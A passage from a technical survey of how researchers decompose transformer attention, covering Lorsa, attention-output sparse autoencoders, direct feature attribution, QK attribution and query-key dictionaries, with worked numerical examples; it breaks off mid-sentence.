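Both experiments either kept the original heads' patterns or ignored patterns. Anthropic's team had first tried to replace the whole layer with a wide one made of many simple heads. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the researchers could not get training to work well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, by Zhengfu He and others at Fudan University, presents a similar idea, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention).

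A Lorsa layer replaces the original heads with several hundred to a thousand times as many small units. Each unit reads one number from every source token and writes along one direction:

$$z_t^u = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}^u\, (w_v^u \cdot x_s), \qquad \hat y_t = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_t^u\, w_o^u$$

Only the $K$ units with the largest $z_t^u$ contribute at a given token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token. Training minimises the error in predicting the original layer's output.

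The 6,000 units in a Pythia layer are less independent than their number suggests, because they have only 96 different attention patterns among them. The researchers wanted to give each unit its own simple queries and keys, but performance fell sharply when these had fewer dimensions than the original heads'. They therefore kept the full size and had groups of units share the same queries and keys. Units in a group often have related functions, though the researchers saw no clear connection in some groups.

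Lorsa's units are about as easy to interpret as the latents of attention-output SAEs of the same size. GPT-4o described 100 units or latents at a time, then tried to use the descriptions to predict their activations or the source tokens they drew on. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Samples of 100 could be too small to detect a modest difference.

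In Llama-3.1-8B, three units split the job of moving information about the first number to the end of the prompt "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

### How many units draw on several heads

For each unit in Pythia-160M, the researchers estimated how much of its output came from each original head, averaged over more than a million tokens. They then counted how many heads it took to account for 90%:

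| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

The paper's main text reports that about 25% of the latents are spread over several heads, but in this breakdown, from its appendix, about half are, and a quarter need exactly two heads. The result also depends on the threshold, since a latent that gets 88% of its output from one head counts as spread. There was no clear trend from early to late layers.

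An induction latent for the word "you", for example, draws about equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads. For induction in general, however, head 5.0 has more than six times the effect of head 5.7. Ranking the heads by this overall effect would make 5.7 seem almost irrelevant, even though it contributes about half of this latent.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that binding units to single heads does less harm than the transcoder result implies. The researchers fixed the queries and keys at the original heads' values, so every unit had to use one original head's attention pattern. This left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned its own queries and keys from scratch. The two results aren't directly comparable, because undoing even a small increase in error can require many more active units. Still, most of what Lorsa reconstructs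 can apparently be built from single-head patterns.

Lorsa also has limitations that affect the count. Most of its units are inactive, as are most latents in SAEs trained on the same layers. Wang and colleagues, who measured the effective rank of attention outputs, initialized each group of units from one original head. The group starts with that head's queries and keys, and with directions that the head uses. This sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction, but it could also make units look more tied to single heads. Anyone who repeats the count should therefore compare results with and without this initialization.

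Agreement between Lorsa and SAEs cannot settle the matter either. Their errors on the same layer are correlated in size and direction, so they seem to miss some of the same information. Both also assume that the output is a sparse sum of fixed directions.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds a new type of unit that performs induction on characters within tokens. According to the release notes for OpenMOSS's software package *Llamascopium*, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 to replace both attention layers and MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has circuit graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B.

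### Encoding each head separately

At the other extreme, a dictionary can encode each head's output separately. Charles O'Neill and Thang Bui did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, using a single dictionary of 200 latents to encode the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

They trained it on just ten prompts for a task. The model can predict the answer for half of them, and the other half are similar prompts with no right answer. A head scores highly if many of its codes occur only on the prompts with a predictable answer. On three tasks, including indirect object identification, this method recovered the heads in published circuits better than three established methods in nearly every comparison, and usually took less than 15 seconds.

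This is a practical success, but it is little evidence against attention superposition. If three heads shared a behaviour, each head's output could still change when the behaviour was needed, and the method would correctly flag all three. The published circuits used for scoring are also lists of heads. A second version of the method recovers some information about how heads work together by counting which codes occur together in pairs of heads.

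### Shared computation or merged outputs

A joint SAE's sparsity penalty itself favors latents that spread over several heads. Suppose two heads always become active together and each writes a vector of length 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2. A single latent covering both heads would have an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because its decoder vector must have length 1 and its activation is therefore the length of the combined vector. The reconstruction is identical, but the standard sparsity penalty is 29% lower and L0 falls from 2 to 1.

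The SAE merges head outputs that regularly occur together into one latent, even if the heads do unrelated things and no later layer uses the combination. It may also learn separate latents for two heads that share a behaviour, because one fixed direction fits their outputs badly if each head's share of the behaviour changes from text to text.

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, after the projection, of a six-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. In one position, three first-layer latents retrieved the pieces played in the last three moves. Heads 6 and 7 both contributed to one of these latents, which the researchers took as a case of attention superposition. Only head 7 contributed to the other two.

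Another latent, two layers later, represented the colours of six squares. Its three largest contributions came from three different moves. In each case one head supplied slightly more than the whole contribution (105% to 113%), and the others were near zero. That head was head 5 for the current player's moves and head 2 for the opponent's. Adding up the contributions by head would show a latent divided between two heads, although each head supplied different information independently of the other. These three contributions made up only a small part of the latent's activation, so the rest might follow a different pattern.

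Heads in one layer run in parallel, so their outputs can only add up or cancel. This suggests using DFA to distinguish the possibilities, by checking whether one head's contribution to a latent is high on the same texts as the full latent.

- If two heads are redundant, either contribution alone should pick out roughly the right texts.
- If they bring different facts, as in the Othello example, each should pick out a recognisable part of them.
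- If the heads depend on cancellation, as in the skip-trigram model, one contribution alone should also be high on many texts where the latent is silent.

The "Which" latent probably fits the first pattern, since its three heads all mainly move information from "Which". Only the third pattern would show that the behaviour can't be seen in any single head. Large decoder entries in several heads are compatible with all three patterns.

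### Attributing a latent to a head

A latent like "board", which draws almost entirely on one head, can reasonably be attributed to that head. If the Lorsa breakdown is a guide, about half of a layer's behaviours may be like this. The survey of GPT-2 Small can't be used to check that figure, because it covered only the latents most concentrated in each head.

When a latent is spread over several heads, labelling it with one head omits the others' contributions. The distribution of DFA shares over many tokens would show whether two heads always contribute together or contribute on different tokens. Ablating a single head can understate its role because other heads may compensate, as backup name-mover heads do when the name-movers are ablated. Removing the latent from the reconstruction removes every head's contribution to it, so this tests the behaviour without first assigning the latent to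 a head.

When a latent is spread over several heads, attribution to source tokens is less affected than attribution to heads. Token attribution sums over heads, so a researcher can identify which tokens contributed to the latent's activation even when no single head is responsible for it.

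## Why output dictionaries do not explain where a head attends

Attribution to source tokens works even when several heads share a latent. But it takes each head's recorded attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the heads attended to those tokens. A better dictionary would not solve this, because $z_{\text{cat}}$ does not contain that information.

### Different reasons, same output

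A head compares queries with keys to get its scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and only then mixes the values. Its output $z$ contains no query, key or score. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that its output is simply the pair of attention weights. If the scores are 2 and 0, then

$$z = \left(\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0},\ \frac{e^0}{e^2 + e^0}\right) \approx (0.88,\ 0.12)$$

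Scores of 5 and 3 give exactly the same output, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

The score of 2 can also arise in several ways. Suppose the first entry of each key records whether the token is a name, and the second records whether it follows "Aunt". The first token has both properties, so its key is (1, 1), and the second has neither, so its key is (0, 0). A query of (2, 0) gives weight only to the first property, (0, 2) gives weight only to the second, and (1, 1) weights both equally. Ignoring the usual scaling, all three queries give the first token a score of 2 and the second a score of 0.

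An SAE computes its latents from $z_{\text{cat}}$ alone. If a head's attention pattern changes but its output and the outputs of the layer's other heads stay the same, every latent keeps the same activation, however wide the dictionary is and however well it reconstructs its input.

The cases still differ in what the head would do on a slightly different text. Adding a third token with a score of 4 would lower the first token's weight from 0.88 to 0.12 if the original scores were 2 and 0, but only to 0.67 if they were 5 and 3. If the first token were a name that did not follow "Aunt", the query (2, 0) would still give it a score of 2, while (0, 2) would give it 0. To predict where the head will attend on another text, a researcher has to know which of these computations took place.

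On longer texts, $z$ does not even determine the attention weights. A head in GPT-2 Small outputs 64 numbers, but at the end of a 128-token text it has 128 attention weights, of which 127 can vary independently because they sum to one. Many different attention patterns therefore give the same output. For example, dividing attention equally between tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the same output as attending only to a token with value (0.5, 0.5). DFA can tell these patterns apart only because it uses the weights recorded during the run.

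A latent often gives a good clue to why a head attends where it does. The "board" latent fires when the current token came before "board" earlier in the text, which suggests that the head matches the current token against earlier ones. But this clue comes from reading many texts on which the latent fires. DFA also shows that the head copied from earlier "board" tokens, but not how it found them.

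### What attribution leaves out

Each entry in the DFA grid is an attention weight multiplied by a term that depends on the source token's value vector. A researcher can trace the value vector back to the residual-stream latents and earlier layers that produced it, but DFA only records the attention weight and can't trace what produced it. Recursive DFA leaves out the same information at every attention layer it passes through. For example, it traced how information about Dave moved to "is" and then to the last token, but it did not explain why either head attended where it did. The single-head dictionaries of Friedman and colleagues have the same limitation, so their rules for when a latent fires also use a dictionary for the layer's input.

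*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) raises two problems with using attention patterns as explanations. First, attention weights may be a poor guide to importance, as Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 after finding a low correlation between the two. Second, a pattern does not show why the model attended to a particular token. DFA helps with the first problem because it also measures what each token's value contributes to the latent, but it does not explain the attention pattern.

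*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice example. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". An earlier attribution graph, a diagram of how active latents contribute to one another and to the output on one prompt, had traced this answer to latents for "B" on the "B" token, but it did not show why the model attended to that token.

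The graph was correct, but it did not explain how the model chose B. A similar graph would have traced "C" to the "C" token if 1945 had been option C, and the graph could have looked just as reasonable if the model had wrongly answered "A". The model's knowledge of when the war ended affects which option the heads attend to, but the graph treated attention as fixed. The graph used transcoders instead of attention-output SAEs, but an attention-output latent for "B" would not explain the choice either, because DFA would only attribute it to the "B" token. Kamath and colleagues later explained part of the choice by examining queries and keys.

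Sometimes the missing step is easy to guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". Anyone who knows about induction heads can suggest why the model attended there. Jermyn and colleagues also note that example texts and attention patterns are often enough to interpret a latent. But Kamath and colleagues report that the missing information about attention made the graphs useless for many prompts.

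### Eight pairs of latents behind head 9.9's attention

Attention-output latents can help explain the attention of a later head, if that head uses them in its queries or keys. Kissane and colleagues investigated one such case in the indirect object task. They already had layer 5 latents that depend on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and", and wanted to know how name-mover head 9.9 uses this information. They studied the following path:

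1. At the second mention of the repeated name, attention layer 5 writes the latents into the residual stream.
2. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, copies this information to the last token.
3. At the last token, head 9.9 uses it in computing a query.
4. Head 9.9 compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, including the name after "and".

The keys come from the residual stream, which a dictionary for layer 5's attention output cannot decompose. The researchers therefore used one of Joseph Bloom's residual-stream SAEs on the key side. A layer 5 latent $i$ and a residual-stream latent $j$ together contribute

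$$s_{ij} = f_i\, g_j\, \big(W_{OV}^{8.6}\, W_O\, d_i\big)^\top\, W_{QK}^{9.9}\, r_j$$

to the attention score. Here $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and decoder vector of the layer 5 latent, while $g_j$ and $r_j$ are those of the residual-stream latent. $W_O$ is the output projection of layer 5, $W_{OV}^{8.6}$ is the OV circuit of head 8.6, and $W_{QK}^{9.9}$ is the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ for head 9.9. The formula omits the normalisation scales, which the researchers recorded and held fixed, and the constant scaling of the scores. Because it stops before the softmax, the contributions add up exactly, apart from terms for the SAEs' biases and errors.

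Across 100 prompts, four layer 5 latents stood out on the query side of the attention score from the last token to the name after "and". Two fire on repeated tokens that first appeared before "and", and two on repeated tokens that first appeared after it. One of the second pair had not stood out in the ablation experiments. The key side had two main latents, both of which appear to fire on names after "and".

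These latents form eight pairs, which explained 62% of the variance in the scores. The terms involving reconstruction error from either SAE together explained about 15%.

The pairs had opposite effects in the two kinds of prompt:

| | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Names in order | Mary and John, then John | John and Mary, then John |
| Where the repeated name first appeared | After "and" | Before "and" |
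| Name after "and" | John, the wrong answer | Mary, the right answer |
| Effect on the score for that name | Lowers it | Raises it |

On ABBA prompts, the circuit makes head 9.9 attend less to John, the repeated name, as the term "S-inhibition" suggests. On BABA prompts, it makes the head attend more to Mary, the correct name or indirect object (IO). The 2022 account had described head 8.6 and similar heads only as suppressing attention to the repeated name, but Kissane and colleagues concluded that these heads partly work by boosting attention to the IO.

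Raising the attention score for "Mary" and lowering the score for "John" can have the same result. If the two names start with equal scores and there are no other tokens, raising the score for "Mary" by 2 and lowering the score for "John" by 2 both give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. An SAE trained on the output of head 9.9 could not distinguish the two changes. The results would differ if a third token had the same initial score as the names. Raising the score for "Mary" would then give it a weight of 0.79, while lowering the score for "John" would give "Mary" a weight of only 0.47, because some of the attention removed from "John" would go to the third token.

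The 62% covers only the part of the score that comes from layer 5 through head 8.6. Other heads and layers also contribute to head 9.9's query. The researchers looked at attention to only one of the two names, so the analysis doesn't show whether the circuit also changes the score for the name before "and". A score also does not determine an attention weight by itself. Kamath and colleagues point out that, in this kind of analysis, explaining a pattern may require knowing why the head did not attend elsewhere.

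The formula also takes as given that head 8.6 has already attended to the second mention of the repeated name, so it explains some of head 9.9's attention but not head 8.6's. A more direct test of the explanation would be to remove the eight pairs from head 9.9's score and check whether the head's attention shifts as predicted.

This analysis needed a dictionary for the keys as well as one for attention outputs, and a path chosen in advance from the 2022 circuit. The researchers also used the weights of head 8.6 directly, which avoided the layer 8 SAE and its poor reconstructions on this task. For an unfamiliar behaviour in GPT-2 Small, there would be 31,680 ways to choose an attention layer, a head in a later layer and a second head in a layer after that, before choosing any tokens. Kissane and colleagues did not present the case as a general solution, and they listed QK circuits among the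 parts of the transformer that their work leaves unexplained.

### Attention latents in attribution graphs

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues tried adding attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs, which could make the SAEs useful without someone choosing a path by hand. The original graphs used cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLPs and whose latents can write to several later layers. An edge between two of these latents sums over every route through the attention heads between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip the attention layer, so there are 13 choices at each layer. Five layers give 371,293 routes, even without counting the different tokens they could pass through.

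Attention-output latents break these routes into single steps. The graph can then show the layer and token where an attention step took place, with example texts for the latent involved. Jermyn and colleagues found this moderately useful, but less than they had expected. The new latents often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it. In simple copying, for example, if the graph already has a latent for "B" at the source and one that predicts "B" at the destination, another for moving "B" adds little.

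Attention-output latents also lack the fixed head loadings of multi-token transcoders, and they are active only on the query side, at the token that receives the information. The researchers therefore generally preferred the transcoders, but these do not explain the attention patterns either, because they reuse the original ones. The researchers also tried attention-output SAEs that span several layers. One version reduced the reconstruction error for a given L0 and made the graphs somewhat simpler, but it did not explain the patterns.

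A few months later, Kamath and colleagues wanted to identify which heads were responsible for each edge. They needed every edge to cross at most one attention layer, and considered three ways to achieve this:

- multi-token transcoders
- attention-output SAEs combined with transcoders for the MLPs
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer

They chose residual-stream SAEs because the other methods' errors accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the attributions. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, so when a separate dictionary reconstructs each output, the errors add up. For example, if ten attention layers and ten MLPs each leave an unrelated error of length 1, the combined error has a length of about 4.5. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the whole sum, so each layer has a single error that does not include the errors of earlier dictionaries.

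This does not contradict the results from Gemma-7B, where a residual-stream SAE increased the loss far more than an SAE on $z_{\text{cat}}$ in the same layer. That experiment replaced one activation at a time, whereas an attribution graph needs dictionaries throughout the model. An attention dictionary can increase the loss only slightly when used in one layer and still contribute to a large error when many dictionaries are used together.

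Residual-stream latents also suit the study of attention because heads compute both queries and keys from the residual stream. But attributions through MLPs are no longer linear, and they may be hard to interpret or apply only to the particular prompt. Transcoders had largely avoided this problem.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had more success with attention latents in a smaller model, Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, placing the attention SAEs after the output projection. They then looked for small groups of latents that account for a particular behaviour.

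To measure a latent's importance, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They chose a number $m$ that describes the model's prediction, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of changing a latent's activation from its value on one input, $a$, to its value on the other, $a'$, is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

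The gradient lets researchers estimate the effects of all latents at once, without changing them one by one. Marks and colleagues found that this simple estimate was too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used a more accurate version with gradients from ten points between the two activations.

A softmax example shows why one gradient may not be enough. If two tokens have scores of 5 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.993, and small changes to its score barely change that weight. Lowering the score to 0 would reduce the weight by 0.49, but the estimate from the gradient is only 0.03.

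These gradients pass through the attention weights as well as the values, so a latent counts as important if it changes where a later head attends. DFA misses such effects because it holds the attention weights fixed. But the gradient combines a latent's effects on queries, keys and values into a single number. A circuit can therefore show that a latent for plural subjects affects a later attention latent without showing whether the plural-subject latent changed where the head attended or provided the information that the head copied.

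Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement. They kept the latents and error terms in a circuit, replaced everything else with averages, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They applied this test from layer 2 onwards, because earlier latents often respond to specific words that might not appear in new sentences. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less than removing those for the residual stream.

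A smaller circuit, studied in detail, handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers and help carry the main subject's grammatical number to the end of that clause. The circuit had 86 nodes but accounted for only 21% of the model's performance on this task.

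The researchers also grouped text by the model's internal activity and gradients, and automatically built circuits for thousands of groups. Some circuits included attention latents for induction and succession. In one group, latents for narrow patterns such as "A3 … A" copied the 3 from the earlier occurrence, and a succession latent then helped predict 4. The attention latents showed that several mechanisms contributed to what had seemed to be one behaviour, but they did not explain how the heads matched the second "A" to the first.

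Some practical uses may not require an explanation of where a head attends. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They found 67 latents that influenced its decisions and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The circuit combined latents from several parts of the model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to attention latents alone. But the researchers could choose which latents to remove by judging what each one represented, without working out why any head attended where it did.

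## Methods that explain where a head attends

To explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, researchers have to break down the attention score. The score is the dot product of a query and a key, so each contribution to it pairs a part from the attending token with a part from the attended token. Some methods take these parts from existing dictionaries, some train new dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns, and others work directly from the model's weights.

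### Scores as sums over pairs of latents

Suppose an SAE trained on the residual stream rewrites the vector at every token as a sum of latents, a bias and an error:

$$x_t = \sum_i f_i(x_t)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_t$$

Substituting this for both tokens in the attention score and multiplying out gives

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\, \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

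Here $t$ is the attending token and $s$ is the attended token. $W_{QK}$, scaling and normalisation follow the same conventions as in the formula for head 9.9. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. The terms add up exactly to the score. If 50 latents are active at each token, each side has 52 parts, including the bias and the error, giving 2,704 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

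The expression in brackets depends only on weights, so one can study it without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed how each latent's decoder vector affects the next layer's queries and keys in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and found that latents were most involved in attention in the middle layers. But a latent's strong effect on a query matters only if it changes the query's dot product with some of the keys, so one still has to examine the pairs.

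Ge and colleagues had already used sums of this kind in 2024 to study heads in the IOI task, but they relied on earlier manual work to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues added a way to find these heads automatically. For each connection between two latents in adjacent layers, they multiply each head's attention weight by the amount its OV circuit passes from the first latent to the second. The product measures how much of the connection the head carries, much as DFA does for attention-output latents. They then apply QK attribution to the heads that carry the most.

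### How induction heads match

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, several heads carry "Sally" from its first occurrence to the second "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues found that two kinds of interaction drive these heads' attention, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. To test the second, they scaled down the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only where these latents entered the chosen heads' attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Because the intervention left the heads' values unchanged, the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, so the prediction changed because of where they attended.

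The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

Induction also requires an earlier head to copy "Aunt" to the position of the first "Sally". A standard previous-token head attends one token back whatever the two tokens are. Here, the largest contributions came from pairing latents for first names at "Sally" with latents for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the token before. The analysis left out positional information, so it doesn't show how much the heads also relied on the two tokens being adjacent.

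One score can have several independent causes, as in a similar prompt where the aunt is called Mary Sue. Latents for "Mary" at the second "Mary" interact with latents for "the token after Mary" at "Sue". Latents for names of aunts and uncles also interact with each other. Mixed pairs of latents, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. The head must therefore compare the tokens along at least two pairs of directions, because with only one, the mixed pairs would contribute too, just as multiplying out $(a+b)(c+d)$ gives $ad$ and $bc$ as well as $ac$ and $bd$.

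Matching can also be much looser than in either example. In the poem with "dream" and "gleam", Luger and colleagues found that the head copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, but matches by sound. The largest contribution to the score comes from pairing an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with "line break after an 'ee' sound". Other heads match words with their translations or antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. They also found that induction heads in middle layers match more loosely than those in early layers, which often match literally.

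Kissane and colleagues used exact repetitions of a pair of tokens to search automatically for induction latents among attention-output latents. The poetry head also handles exact repetitions, so a search of this kind could correctly classify its latents as induction latents without showing that the head also matches by sound.

### Choosing an answer and checking a claim

Kamath and colleagues found that, in the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the relevant heads attend to tokens with latents for "correct answer". Part of this attention comes from the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The tendency is stronger when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

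To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" latents on the tokens of option B and added them to the tokens of option A or C. This changed the model's answer, which supports the explanation of how the heads choose between the options. That explanation doesn't cover how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" latents combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but the SAEs' errors hid the contributions from other tokens.

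In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. In both cases, the latents that lead to the answer receive much of their input from the "banana" token, so an attribution to source tokens would look similar for the two prompts. The prompts differ in which heads carry the information. Kamath and colleagues describe concordance heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads, which attend when they do not.

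QK attribution explains this difference. The pair of yellow and banana latents raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while the pair of red and banana latents has the opposite effect. On the yellow prompt, the researchers weakened a "yellow" latent and added a "red" one, changing only the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

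The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the right answer and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this for either the banana or the sum. Instead, the heads appear to check directly whether two properties fit together. The researchers call this conclusion preliminary and don't yet know which properties the heads can check.

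Luger and colleagues found a head with a related but narrower pattern. They used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The cosine similarity between a country's query vector and the key vectors of its own cities averaged −0.47, while the similarity with foreign cities was close to zero. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights turned a positive similarity into a negative one.

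On ordinary text, the head's behaviour was much less clear. In one example, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". QK attribution traced this to a latent about Zambia that an earlier head had written at "a", after attending to the name of a Zambian organisation. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head attended to "a" only because of information the model had stored there, which neither an attention pattern nor attribution to source tokens would reveal. But many other examples did not clearly fit the rule, so it probably describes only part of what the head does.

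### Dictionaries trained on attention patterns

Latents from a residual-stream SAE may be a poor choice for studying one attention layer, because the SAE has to reconstruct everything in the residual stream, including information the layer does not use. Some variation in attention scores also barely affects the attention weights. For example, if a head gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of −5, changing the lower score to −8 has almost no effect on the weights. A dictionary trained to reconstruct all queries and keys accurately uses capacity on such differences.

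Wynroe and Sharkey addressed this in 2024 by training latents to reproduce attention patterns. Their method has two stages:

1. Two sparse networks read the residual stream. One predicts the queries of all the heads in a layer and the other predicts their keys. Training mainly rewards them for reproducing the layer's attention patterns.
2. A learned mask then removes as many pairs of query and key latents as possible while keeping the patterns accurate.

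They tested the method on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, using 2,400 query latents and 2,400 key latents, with an average of 14 to 20 active on each side. Each layer's 12 heads allow about 69 million combinations of query latent, key latent and head, and the mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 of them. Replacing the real attention patterns with the reconstructed ones preserved nearly all the performance that the model loses when the patterns are ablated.

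Both results are weaker than they sound. Between 80% and 95% of the latents had died during training. If 90% die on each side, only 1% of the pairs have two live latents, even before the mask is applied. The mask removed 80% to 90% of the pairs of live latents. Ablating the patterns also did relatively little damage to the model, so recovering the lost performance is an easy test, as it is for attention-output SAEs in layers that matter little.

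Head 10.0 is known to copy names and head 10.7 to suppress copying, but the same pair of name latents contributed most to both heads' attention to names. The heads differ in the effect they have after attending, so a query-key dictionary alone could not distinguish copying from suppression. Attention-output latents can, because they raise or lower the name's logit. Many other pairs of latents were hard to interpret, and the method was not tested on larger models.

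In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues tried a more restrictive design called QK diagonalisation. It gives each unit one encoder for queries and one for keys, and allows a query encoder to interact only with its own partner:

$$\hat s_{ts} = \sum_i a_i(q_t)\, b_i(k_s)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations of unit $i$ on the query and key sides. A softmax turns the reconstructed scores into an attention pattern, which training compares with the original. The 2,400 units have only 2,400 query-key pairs, so the method doesn't need a large table of interactions.

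The simplest version, with one direction per encoder, did not match the patterns well. The researchers had trouble getting the normalised error down to about 0.25 or less while keeping far fewer units active than the head has dimensions. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction units accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many units there were in total. When they trained on one head at a time, most of the other units were dead. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, the other units were active but tended to cancel one another out.

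The induction units found by QK diagonalisation were usually interpretable. Some matched surnames, others matched syllables in words beginning with C or K, and others matched words for directions. These units correspond to kinds of match, whatever the head goes on to copy, whereas an attention-output SAE divides induction by the predicted next token, with latents such as "'board' is next". A full account of an induction head would need both dictionaries, but neither shows how its units combine with the other's.

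Jermyn and colleagues suspected the design was at fault and began to test units with several directions on each side. Luger and colleagues also doubt that a sum of one-directional heads can approximate every real head. They suggest that many attention behaviours might need only two to six directions, but some could need nearly all of a head's dimensions. The head that selects relevant content, including answers to multiple-choice questions, may be one such case.

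### Finding the relevant directions without a dictionary

If researchers already know which property they want to study, they can look for it directly in a head's queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* compares keys that match a query on that property with keys that do not, while keeping everything else the same. The method averages the products $q k^\top$ over each group and subtracts:

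$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Suppose the query is (2, 1), a matching key is (1, 3) and a non-matching key is (0, 3). The second entry of the keys cancels, leaving

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 6 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

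A singular value decomposition of the result gives the relevant direction in each space, up to scale. Here the directions are (2, 1) for queries and (1, 0) for keys. If the property involves several directions, the decomposition finds several.

The researchers first trained small attention heads on artificial data with two known properties. The method recovered the right number of directions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. With too few dimensions, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions and the counts were wrong.

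In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the researchers studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. One direction was enough for each of five categories, such as fruits and animals. Swapping the parts of two keys in the five-dimensional space spanned by these directions moved much more attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it than the same swap in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention did not move, so the heads also use information that the method did not find.

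A second experiment used prompts that placed nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. The heads used both the order of the objects and their identity. Order took up two or three directions, and identity usually took up nine or ten. Changing both order and identity in the keys moved most of the attention to a different box, while changing only one moved less. The researchers also split the attention scores into contributions from order, identity and everything else. On one prompt, this revealed partial mistakes that the softmax could have hidden, in which scores favoured the wrong boxes.

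The main limitation is that researchers have to choose the property in advance. In the artificial task, heads with enough dimensions split a property into smaller independent parts, so the chosen property may not be the unit the head uses. By contrast, a dictionary can reveal properties that researchers weren't looking for.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, avoid choosing a property by decomposing the query-key matrix itself. Its singular value decomposition gives 64 pairs of directions for each head in GPT-2 Small, so the score becomes a sum of 64 terms:

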